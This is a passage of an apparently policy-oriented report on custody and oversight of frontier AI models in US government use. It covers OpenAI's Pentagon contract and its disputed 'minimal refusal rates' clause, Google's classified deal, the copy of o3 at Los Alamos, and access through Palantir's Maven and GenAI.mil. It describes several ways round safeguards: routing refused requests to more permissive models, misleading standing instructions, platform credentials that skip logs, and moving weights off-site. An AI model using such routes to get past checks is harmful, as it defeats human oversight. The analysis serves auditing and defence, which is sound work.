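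The 27 February amendments also contain a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The heading is evidence that the parties agreed on something about oversight, which could be OpenAI's right to monitor the Pentagon's use, the Pentagon's right to inspect OpenAI's safeguards, or a schedule of meetings. This section may well deal with the safety stack, but that is a guess based on the heading.

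None of the released xAI or Google papers has such a section, but those papers come from earlier prototype work, for which OpenAI may not have had an oversight section either. The government had not yet released the contracts that put xAI's and Google's models on classified networks, so the available papers don't show whether OpenAI won a protection its rivals did without.

| OpenAI's claim | What the released papers add |
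|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Nothing in the passages The Intercept describes |
| OpenAI runs the safety stack | A "System Oversight" heading with no readable text |
| No "guardrails off" models | A disputed clause on refusals, and a later section that the government redacted |
| Cleared staff in the loop | Embedded engineers, but no mention of safety researchers in the reported passages |

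### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The disputed clause is in a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, which expands the 2025 prototype deal. OpenAI's deliverables included testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

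The argument was over whether the released text was the text OpenAI had agreed to. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives the sequence:

1. The Intercept asked the Pentagon for final, executed contracts only and told it to leave out drafts. None of the papers it received carries a draft marking.
2. A Justice Department lawyer, who represents the Pentagon in the lawsuit, confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed and executed version.
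3. The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Hours after the confirmation, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard it because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
4. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, suggested that the document might be a draft but was unsure what it was. Tiedeman promised a full account of the mistake, then stopped replying.
5. Days later the Justice Department lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, with no date.

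OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans denied that the company had ever agreed to language requiring minimal refusal rates. He said the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, which removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's, because it would also be true if the phrase had once been in force and was later replaced.

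OpenAI's account of the final wording is probably right. A records office can easily release the wrong file, and a lawyer who relied on that file would have confirmed it in good faith. The retraction also came from a government lawyer in a live court case, where a false statement would carry a penalty. But both parties have an interest in the denial, and neither had produced the executed text when The Intercept published. The Intercept also has a stake, which it disclosed, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The paper signed on 6 February proves agreement to something called P00003, but not to a particular draft.

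Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. We don't know what the parties agreed to instead. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading about refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted all of its text. An auditor with clearance could quickly find out by comparing the executed P00003 with that section.

### Why a more permissive model weakens a gate

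Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, took "minimal refusal" to mean little or no safeguards on the model. That may go too far, because classifiers and human reviewers could still be in place around a model that never refuses, though they would have more to catch.

Suppose users send 1,000 requests that break the agreed limits, and a classifier blocks 90% of them. The other 100 reach the model. If the model refuses 80% of those, 20 succeed. If it refuses only 5%, 95 succeed:

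100 × (1 − 0.80) = 20

100 × (1 − 0.05) = 95

Nearly five times as many forbidden requests get an answer, even though nobody has moved the weights, changed an account or altered the classifier. The figures are invented, and the real difference would probably be smaller, because a request worded innocently enough to pass the classifier may well get past the model too.

Refusals also bring in other people. An analyst whose request is refused has to reword it, ask a colleague or seek an exception, and each attempt adds an entry to the log. If the model complies the first time, the log shows a single entry that looks like ordinary work, so the person reading it has less to notice.

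A customer can reasonably ask for fewer refusals. OpenAI's consumer chatbot refuses to rank targets for a drone strike, which is lawful work for an air force in some circumstances, and when a model keeps refusing legitimate tasks, people turn to other tools that may keep fewer records. If refusals are reduced, the contract should specify which kinds of request the change covers, and whoever approves it should check whether the classifiers and reviewers can handle the extra load.

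### Google's classified agreement

Google signed its own classified deal on 27 April 2026. A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg, and Google said it had amended its existing contract and that the deal included API access (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and get answers back without needing the weights. API access alone doesn't show who holds the weights inside the classified network.

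The detailed terms of Google's agreement come from a report in the technology publication The Information, which Reuters summarised but could not verify. According to that report, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. A source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios, and its article *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts Google's terms with OpenAI's.

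| Term | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | "Shall not be intentionally used" for it | "Should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Safety settings | OpenAI says it has "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |
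| Say over operations | None, according to Altman | No right to control or veto lawful decisions |

The row on safety settings matters most for custody. OpenAI says it decides who can change the software around the model. Under the reported terms of Google's agreement, Google helps make changes that the government requests. Its engineers would know about the changes they helped make, but they would have little contractual ground to refuse them.

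The clause's safety depends largely on who can invoke it for the government. If a single office can ask for looser filters on its own authority, a faction in that office can use the clause. It is much safer if a named senior official must make the request, give written reasons and send a copy to an inspector general. It is unclear from the public reports which rule applies.

The surveillance wording also looks weak, because "should not" is softer than "shall not" and the exception for appropriate human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google's spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight.

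Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that Google and xAI had earlier accepted the Pentagon's all-lawful-uses standard and removed some model-level restrictions. For the GenAI.mil portal, OpenAI accepted the same standard but offered ChatGPT with its usual guardrails.

### Whether these terms amount to a veto

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael as arguing that the military's rules and policies cannot be in the hands of one private company. Khlaaf, who is no ally of the Pentagon, similarly worries that companies are making decisions about warfare that belong to the state.

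The objection fails against Google's reported terms. According to the report that Reuters relayed, Google gets no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions and has to help loosen the filters.

OpenAI's terms are harder to judge, but nothing in the published extracts gives the company a say in operational decisions. "You do not get to make operational decisions," Altman told employees on 3 March, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He added that the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

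But whoever sets a classifier decides which jobs the model will do. Suppose an intelligence cell needs ten thousand intercepted messages sorted by morning, and a classifier blocks the job after wrongly flagging it as domestic surveillance. OpenAI would have withheld help on a lawful task, and the delay could matter, though this would not be a veto because the cell could use its own analysts or another vendor's model. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist, argues more broadly that OpenAI's control of the cloud deployment and safety software may constrain the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted.

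It is unclear whether OpenAI could refuse a lawful request that its classifier had blocked. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims full discretion over its safeguards, and the extracts it published do not include the clause that grants this discretion. If the lawful-use term prevails, OpenAI's position is closer to Google's than its announcement suggests. Otherwise, OpenAI has a veto, though only over what its own model will do. Altman's comments to staff suggest that bargaining power matters as much as the contract's wording. Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

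The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" makes that position precarious, because a vendor that can update classifiers on a running system has more opportunity to build in restrictions than Anthropic had.

A contract can also let the vendor's cleared staff read alerts without giving them the power to stop a request. The government could decide in advance what the classifiers may block, keep an emergency override for itself, and send a record of every override to the vendor's cleared staff and to an office outside the operating unit. The government needs those records as much as the vendor does. Tillipman considers the government's failure to secure adequate transparency and audit rights a more serious problem than the dispute over whose restrictions should prevail.

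## A copy on government hardware: OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In 2025, OpenAI delivered a copy of one of its models to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which works on US nuclear weapons. The model runs on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. In contrast, OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon keeps its models in a cloud.

There is less evidence here than for Claude Gov: announcements by the parties and one report by a journalist who visited the laboratory. It leaves little doubt about who has the machine, but much of the rest is inference.

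### From the agreement to classified work

On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership to "install" OpenAI's newest reasoning models, the o-series, on Venado. It planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The parties had not yet settled on a version, which OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) described as "o1 or another o-series model".

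The model installed at Los Alamos was o3. In *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a report for Vox, Keating (2026) writes that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and the weights in locked metal briefcases. Keating did not visit until January 2026 and gives no source for the scene. Vox's publisher also has a partnership with OpenAI, which the article discloses. The story is still plausible, because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet and a file the size of Mistral Large 4, about one terabyte, fits on a portable drive. If the account is right, a complete copy of the model left OpenAI's control, and the guards and locks protected it only in transit.

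On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, "after moving to a classified network earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research. On that timeline, the copy of o3 spent about three months on a less restricted network. An auditor should ask what happened to the drives in the briefcases, and whether any server or backup from those months still holds the model's weights.

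The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, published a version of the August announcement that identifies the models only as "o-series" (NNSA, 2025). An inventory needs to list the exact model, since two models from the same series can refuse different requests.

### The hardware and the organisations around it

The computer maker HPE built Venado in 2024. It has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with an accelerator, and 920 superchips without accelerators. In August 2025 it was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer.

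OpenAI does not publish o3's size, so take the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model that needs 1,000 GB. NVIDIA sells the Grace Hopper chip with either 96 or 144 GB of accelerator memory. With the smaller version, sixteen chips would hold the model and leave room for requests in progress:

16 × 96 GB = 1,536 GB

16 ÷ 2,560 = 0.6% of the machine's accelerators

A second, unregistered copy could therefore run on a small part of Venado. Supercomputers normally record which account ran each job and on which chips, so the copy would probably appear in those records. But the people who could start the copy may also maintain the records.

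Researchers at all three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Venado is closed to the internet but not strictly air-gapped, because a classified network has to connect it to those desktops, some of which are in California. A contract that used only the term "air-gapped" would not specify which other systems can reach the model.

A private company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, so the people who look after the copy from day to day are probably Triad's employees and not federal officials. Other contractors manage Livermore and Sandia. A contract that gives custody to "the government" should state whether that includes the contractor, and which federal official supervises the contractor's administrators.

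Microsoft's role is unclear. In January 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would "work with Microsoft" on the deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that the two companies would deploy the model together. The August announcement credits HPE, NVIDIA and OpenAI but does not mention Microsoft. OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure, so Microsoft may have supplied the serving software or engineers to set it up, but it may also have dropped out. An auditor should find out whether Microsoft handled a copy of the weights on its way to Los Alamos and whether any Microsoft staff have or had accounts on the system.

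### The machine, the administrators and the keys

The public record settles only who possesses the machine. Venado stands in Los Alamos's computing centre, and the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, called it a "government computing resource". The laboratory also moved the whole machine to another network, which cut off several research projects. Neither OpenAI nor, evidently, the scientists who lost access could have prevented the move.

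The record doesn't establish who has administrator rights. Los Alamos National Laboratory has its own director for high-performance computing, Gary Grider. According to a 2026 headline on the laboratory's news page, most of its computing now runs on OpenCHAMI, an open-source system for managing supercomputers. Both facts suggest that the laboratory's staff administer its machines, probably including Venado. However, HPE's engineers may have maintenance accounts, and cleared OpenAI employees may run the serving software. Even if OpenAI employees do run that software, the computer's administrators can usually override them.

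None of the public accounts mentions decryption keys, or even whether the files are encrypted. The locked briefcases are no evidence either way. There are three main possibilities, and possession means something different in each:

- If the files are not encrypted, anyone who administers the storage can read and copy them.
- If the laboratory holds the key, a storage administrator also needs the cooperation of whoever keeps it. This is a real check only if they are different people.
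- If OpenAI holds the key, the laboratory has a file that it cannot load without OpenAI. The company could then stop the model at the next restart by withholding the key.

OpenAI could not send a key over the internet to a closed system, so the third arrangement would need a cleared employee on site or a sealed device. Either would be awkward for a tool that three laboratories use every day, so the laboratory can probably start the model by itself, but this is a guess. Even if the stored files are encrypted, the most senior administrators may be able to access the weights in the accelerators' memory while the model runs, unless the chips' settings prevent it.

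Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, so the Pentagon's rules on agency-held keys don't apply there. Keys would matter much less for a model that anyone can download, such as Mistral Large 4. Guarding the file would then achieve little, and the useful controls would be on the classified data, the computers and the logs.

### The five custody questions

| Question | The laboratories and the NNSA | OpenAI and Microsoft |
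|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Probably the storage administrators, with the key holder if the files are encrypted | Nobody over the internet; any access on site is unknown |
| Who can run it? | Researchers at three laboratories (documented); probably administrators directly | Nobody over the internet; possibly cleared staff on site |
| Who can change it? | Probably administrators; the permission to fine-tune is unknown | OpenAI can offer a new version, which somebody has to bring in |
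| Who can stop it? | Los Alamos, which controls the machine | Nobody remotely; OpenAI at a restart, if it holds the key |
| Who sees its records? | Unknown; probably at least the administrators | Nobody remotely; cleared OpenAI researchers may see some |

The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and Vox reports that the results are now used to train AI. It does not specify which models, so o3 may not be one of them. But if Los Alamos fine-tuned o3 on such records, the new weights could contain nuclear secrets. OpenAI could then no longer take the model back, and most of its staff could not lawfully inspect it. Before any fine-tuning, an agreement should settle who owns the resulting file and who will eventually destroy it.

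As for records, the only sign of an outside check is a sentence in OpenAI's January 2025 announcement. In it, OpenAI promised that the nuclear security work would have "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. The sentence doesn't specify who does the review, whether the reviewer can reject a use case, or whether anyone reviews the work again after it begins.

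OpenAI published it before the installation, and the August announcements do not mention it, so it is evidence only of intention. Even a strict review of use cases would miss a lot. A reviewer might approve "research on how plutonium ages" and never see the thousands of questions that follow, so somebody would have to read the logs to catch any that have nothing to do with plutonium.

### What the agency gains

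The main benefit of the copy on Venado is that it would keep working if OpenAI went bankrupt, withdrew o3 or fell out with the government, provided the laboratory can start it without OpenAI. A fixed model also suits weapons research. Because the United States no longer tests its warheads, scientists rely on simulations and old test data, and they may want to repeat an analysis years later with the same version.

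Uninterrupted access becomes more valuable as people come to rely on the model. Grider told Keating that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". That dependence also makes the model harder to shut down, because a manager who suspects misuse by one group may hesitate to cut off three laboratories that need it.

The second gain is secrecy, for questions as well as data. If a physicist asked why the plutonium in one type of warhead was ageing faster than expected, an adversary could learn from the question alone where to look for a weakness. On Venado, the question stays on the classified network, and OpenAI's ordinary staff and systems never receive it. The laboratory can also use the model on some of its data without sending that data out. Other data remains out of the model's reach. Keating saw magnetic tapes with nuclear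 information so sensitive that Los Alamos keeps it off any accessible network.

The laboratory's independence from the vendor is more limited. As with Claude Gov, the vendor cannot reach the running copy, but it trained refusals into the model before delivering it. The announcements do not state whether OpenAI adjusted those refusals for weapons work. The laboratory also depends on OpenAI for newer models, and by late 2026 a model from spring 2025 is old. Another headline on the laboratory's news page reports increased use of "models" on Venado at the partnership's first anniversary. The plural may mean that OpenAI has delivered later versions, but it could also include other companies' models.

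In July 2026, NNSA announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with newer NVIDIA chips (NNSA, 2026). One is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science, according to Vox. If OpenAI's models go onto both, the same custody questions will apply to at least two more copies, probably with different users and network rules.

Vox also reports that supercomputers at Los Alamos last about three to five years. By that estimate, the lab will retire Venado between 2027 and 2029, and its disks will still contain the weights unless somebody erases them.

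### What the agency loses

The agency gives up outside monitoring. If somebody repeatedly asks the public version of ChatGPT how to grow a dangerous pathogen, OpenAI has a chance to notice. On Venado, nobody will notice unless the laboratory does its own monitoring and somebody reads the results. A reviewer at the laboratory would have one advantage over OpenAI. Los Alamos studies defences against biological threats, and the reviewer could find out whether the user works on that research. But the reviewer might report to the same manager as the user.

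Repairs also take longer. OpenAI can tighten a classifier on its own servers the same day it discovers a problem, but at Los Alamos somebody has to carry the new software to the site, and the laboratory has to check and install it. If the fault is in the weights, the laboratory needs a new version of the model. One commenter on a LessWrong post by van der Weij about the Vox article complained about o3 bluffing and hoped that the laboratory used it only for tasks whose results people could verify. This is one user's impression, but verifying results is sensible with any model whose maker cannot correct it quickly.

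For custody, the greatest loss is a second party that can refuse. If the laboratory can start the model by itself, nobody at OpenAI has to agree to a new use or even know about it. The armed guards and closed network do not make up for this, because they keep outsiders away, and anyone starting a new use there would be an insider with a valid account.

The government could partly replace a check by OpenAI by having Livermore monitor how Los Alamos uses the models. The two laboratories have different managers and already review each other's assessments of nuclear warheads. The NNSA could have cleared staff at Livermore receive Venado's logs directly, in a form that administrators at Los Alamos cannot edit. This check would be stronger than OpenAI's in that the reviewers would understand the work, but weaker in that both laboratories answer to the NNSA, so an order from the top could stop both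 from reporting problems.

A faction that wanted to use the model to search citizens' private files for critics of a minister would probably want to move the copy from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, to an agency that has such files and a few suitable servers. The weights arrived in a briefcase and could leave the same way. Los Alamos has strict rules against taking classified material off the site without permission, but a transfer ordered by a senior official would have permission. The agreement with the vendor should therefore name the machines on which the copy may exist, and require the vendor's written consent and notice to an inspector general before anyone moves it to another machine.

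## Access through an intermediary: Palantir and GenAI.mil

Unlike Los Alamos, which has a full copy of o3 on its own machine, most government users open a portal or a piece of military software that passes their requests to a model running elsewhere. The operator of this intermediary platform may be a company, such as Palantir, or the agency itself, as with the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. The operator may never have access to the weights, but it can decide who uses the model, what instructions the model is given, and what records are kept.

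### What happens to a request

Palantir connects language models to its customers' data through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Suppose an analyst asks it which vehicles near a bridge have moved since yesterday. Judging by two of the company's manuals, Palantir's *Enable AIP features* and Palantir's *AIP architecture*, the request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The platform checks who the analyst is. Administrators can open AIP to everyone, to certain user groups or to nobody.
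2. It adds standing instructions, which a developer wrote for this kind of task, and the vehicle sightings that the analyst has permission to see.
3. It selects a model. The developer or the user has chosen one from the model families that administrators have switched on.
4. It sends the finished text to the servers that run the model and receives the answer.
5. It records what the analyst and the software did, including any further steps that the answer set off.

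Only the fourth step involves the weights, and they can stay on another company's servers throughout. The platform's administrators still have a good deal of power over the model's use. They can switch off a model family for one organisation and leave it on for another, and Palantir warns that disabling a family breaks every workflow that relies on it. For users who have no other route to the model, disabling it has the same effect as shutting it down.

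The platform's staff may also be able to bypass the platform's gates. In systems like this, the servers that run the model usually recognise the platform's account and not the individual analyst. Anyone who can use that account may be able to send requests without the identity check or the log entry, even though they cannot read or move the weights. An auditor should ask who holds the platform's credentials, as well as who administers the model's servers.

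The model's maker is unlikely to see how a customer uses the model through AIP. According to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, the companies that host outside models for AIP do not keep prompts or answers, and their staff cannot see them. This protects the customer's secrets, but it leaves the platform's log as the only full record. The manuals describe the ordinary commercial product, and Palantir says features may differ between customers, so a classified installation may work differently.

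### Maven and the companies behind it

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for intelligence analysis and targeting, and Palantir is its lead contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the system combines drone video, satellite images and other data on one map, ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike a target, and lets a user order the strike. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 users by May 2026.

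Language models reach Maven through AIP. They answer questions about the data, look for patterns in thousands of detections and help users draft courses of action. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, from conversations at Palantir, that language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a customised application. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

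Maven also shows how far software can reduce the number of people a large operation needs. CSIS quotes an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic only in November 2024, so most of the reduction probably came from image recognition and from having all the data in one place. A faction that obtained only a copy of Claude's weights would therefore get only part of what Maven's users have. It would lack the data feeds, of which US Central Command's version had 179 in 2024. Administrator accounts on Maven would give a faction both the feeds and the model, without it having to copy anything.

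It is not clear who held Claude's weights. Albergotti reported that the government could use Claude through Amazon's Top Secret cloud and through Palantir's AIP, whereas Scientific American described Palantir as hosting the model inside military networks. Palantir's manual for commercial customers includes an example that uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models. Most likely, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, stored the weights, and Palantir could only send requests to the model. But "hosting" could also mean that Palantir had its own copy, and only an inventory of copies would show whether it did.

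Responsibility inside the Pentagon is also divided. A memo of 9 March 2026 moved oversight of Maven to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and according to Bloomberg (2026) it made the Army responsible for all Maven contracts. The office that can demand a log may therefore be different from the one that signs the contract requiring the vendor to provide it.

### How usage terms pass down a chain of contracts

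An intermediary can use a model only on the supplier's terms, and it normally has to impose those terms on its own customers. Commercial companies do this openly. Coveo's *Third-party AI models*, a page for its search-software customers, requires them to follow the usage rules of Microsoft, Amazon and the other suppliers behind its service. Palantir makes a customer's administrator accept the terms for each model family before switching it on.

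A model developer's rule against mass surveillance of Americans, for example, has to be passed on by a cloud company and then a platform company to reach an agency. One contract may omit the rule or reduce it to "applicable policies". The agency's contract with the platform company may permit every lawful use, which leaves the platform company with two promises it cannot both keep. Even if every contract preserves the rule, one administrator accepts the terms for thousands of people, most of whom may never read the rule.

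Enforcement also weakens along the chain. The model's maker would have a claim against the cloud or platform company that signed its contract, but probably not against the unit that broke the rule. The platform company can see the breach in its logs, but it may not want to report a large customer. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. Albergotti writes that Palantir declines on principle to control how the US government uses its technology.

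The dispute over the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, shows information flowing from Anthropic through Palantir to the Pentagon. Palantir was the software company in the court's account of that episode. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael recounts that Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. A defence official told Albergotti that a senior Palantir executive took the conversation as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic called that account false and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. On either version, Anthropic could not see for itself how the military used Claude, and Palantir told the Pentagon about Anthropic's attitude. Nothing in the public record shows Palantir telling Anthropic about the Pentagon's use of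 the model.

A developer's terms sometimes still limit how its model is used when access runs through an intermediary. In September 2025 Semafor, Albergotti's publication, reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors who worked with federal law enforcement and wanted exceptions to its rules, including the rule on surveillance of US citizens. Those contractors had read the terms and asked first, but Anthropic might never have learned of a contractor that went ahead without asking.

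The government's own orders can also change as they pass down. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon later narrowed the ban to using Anthropic's products on defence contracts, and that two memos from its chief information officer moved the deadline for removing them. A subcontractor working from the first version would have had the wrong scope and deadline.

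A drafter can attach the same text, with a date and version number, to every contract in the chain. The intermediary should also be required to report suspected breaches to someone with the necessary clearance at the model's maker, and to an official outside the unit concerned.

### GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own portal

The Pentagon is itself the intermediary for GenAI.mil, a portal it launched on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government (War Department, 2025). Versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5.

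Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. At the start of July it had almost 1.7 million users, out of a workforce of about 3 million (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, it had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

None of these people needs the weights, and the public announcements do not establish who has them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the models as running "inside of a government environment" in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). That could mean servers the Pentagon administers or a commercial cloud with the right approval. A commercial cloud is more likely for Gemini, which comes from Google's cloud division. Stanley also said he would rather pay for a licence than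 own software, which suggests that the vendors or their cloud companies keep the files. But he added that the Pentagon would customise commercial models with its own data. If that includes fine-tuning, the contract needs to specify who keeps the new weights.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's complaint that GenAI.mil has no API access. This frustrates people who want help with their email, but it may also be the portal's most useful safeguard. Users have to work through the portal's own screens, so someone with an ordinary account would struggle to run ten million private files through the model. If the Pentagon adds an API, as users want, it should decide at the same time who may use it and at what volume.

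The portal's safeguards may be weaker than those on the public products. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. Albergotti, however, reported that OpenAI's terms for the portal kept ChatGPT's usual guardrails in place. Both reports predate the August launch, so neither is firm evidence of what the current versions refuse.

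When an agency runs its own portal, there is no outside company between it and the vendor, so the chain of contracts is shorter and there are fewer places where terms can get lost. But the team that built GenAI.mil is part of Michael's office, and Michael also negotiates with the vendors, so the people who agree on a model's limits may be close colleagues of those who would have to record a breach.

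### Who can change the set-up, and who would notice

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in Maven tests who can switch models. The department's leadership made the decision. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* reports that a Marine Corps colonel said his service would not use Claude there because of the department's guidance. By September, Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Anthropic could not prevent the switch, and the switch did not require its help.

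A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple, but a Reuters source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of Maven, because the company had used Anthropic's tools to build many of its prompts and workflows. Both are probably right, because the switch itself is quick but prompts that suit one model may work badly with the next.

People noticed this switch because it followed a public quarrel. A less publicized switch, from a strict version of a model to a looser one, might go unnoticed because users could attribute a change in the answers to an ordinary update.

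Far more people can change the instructions. Palantir's tools for Maven let users build their own assistants and functions without writing code. On GenAI.mil, staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the portal's first five months, according to War Department figures reported by DefenseScoop. Whoever makes an agent can give it standing instructions. A false statement in them about who is asking or who has approved the work can affect every later answer, because the model cannot check it. Colleagues who use the agent may never see these instructions.

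| Action | Maven | GenAI.mil | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model | Customer's administrators or Palantir, under Pentagon guidance | Portal administrators; users can also choose among three products | Users, if the answers change; the vendor, perhaps, from lower payments |
| Alter standing instructions | Developers, and users with the agent-building tools | Anyone who builds an agent | Probably nobody, unless someone reviews changes |
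| Read the logs | Unknown; probably platform administrators | Unknown; probably portal administrators | Another office, if it keeps a record of who opens them |

The volume of records is a problem in itself. GenAI.mil's users sent tens of millions of prompts in five months. If the figure was 30 million, that is about 200,000 a day:

30,000,000 ÷ 150 days = 200,000

No team could read them all, so software has to pick the few that a person will see. Whoever sets the software's rules decides, in practice, what the agency can notice.

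A commercial practice offers a starting point for handling changes of model. GitLab, which sells tools for programmers, promises customers 30 days' notice of a new AI vendor in its *AI Continuity Plan*. Customers have a contractual right to object and, if they cannot turn off the new vendor's processing, a chance to leave. A military system sometimes has to switch faster, so a clause could allow an immediate switch among models the agency has already approved, with same-day notice to an office outside the unit, and keep the waiting period for new models. The clause should treat a change in a model's safeguards as a change of model.

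### Eight suppliers on classified networks

Until early 2026, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Michael said he was alarmed when he realised this, because a single refusal or outage could have left troops without the tool during an operation. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were already authorised to operate there.

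Some of the eight companies make models, while others, such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, mainly supply the infrastructure that models run on, so eight agreements do not mean eight models. Michael also said that the group included open-source suppliers. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so any controls on its use have to be elsewhere, for example in the platform.

Having models from several vendors protects the Pentagon if one vendor goes bankrupt, falls behind or withholds its next version, because work can continue on another's model. Kahn told DefenseScoop that access to several models also helps users learn the models' limits by comparing their answers. A vendor that objects to a lawful operation can no longer delay it, which addresses Michael's complaint about private companies controlling the military's choices.

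The same arrangement weakens any safeguard that depends on a particular vendor. A user whose request one model refuses can try another, so a platform is at least as permissive as its most permissive model. In Mistral's refusal tests, Mistral Large 4 answered about 3% of the malicious prompts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 49%, so someone with access to both would get an answer to at least 49%. Those figures illustrate the effect but don't describe the models on the Pentagon's networks.

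The vendors' terms are unequal too. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safeguards, whereas Google reportedly has to adjust its own when the government asks, although Michael said in March that he wanted to give every company "the same exact terms". If OpenAI's classifier blocked a job, the platform's operator might send it to Gemini. OpenAI's cleared staff could see the blocked attempt, if they can read the alerts, but not the later run on Gemini. Each vendor sees at most its own share of the traffic, and only the intermediary could see all of it.

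This makes the platform the natural place for controls that must apply whichever model a user picks. The platform has access to the user's identity, the data they have opened and sometimes their stated purpose, none of which a vendor's classifier can check. It could require a second person's approval for a bulk search of Americans' records, and it could alert a reviewer if a user sends a refused request to another model. Palantir advertises controls based on role and purpose, and logs of every action by people and agents, so much of the necessary technology already exists. Its value depends on whether the operator's administrators can switch it off, and on whether the alerts go to someone who does not report to those administrators.

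## Working out who could run an ungated copy

A platform's administrators may be able to switch off its controls, and server administrators may be able to bypass them. Every way of supplying a government with a frontier model has some weakness of this kind. To compare the options, an auditor has to work out who could run a copy outside the agreed approvals and records, how many people that would take, and whether anyone else would notice.

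### The arrangements compared

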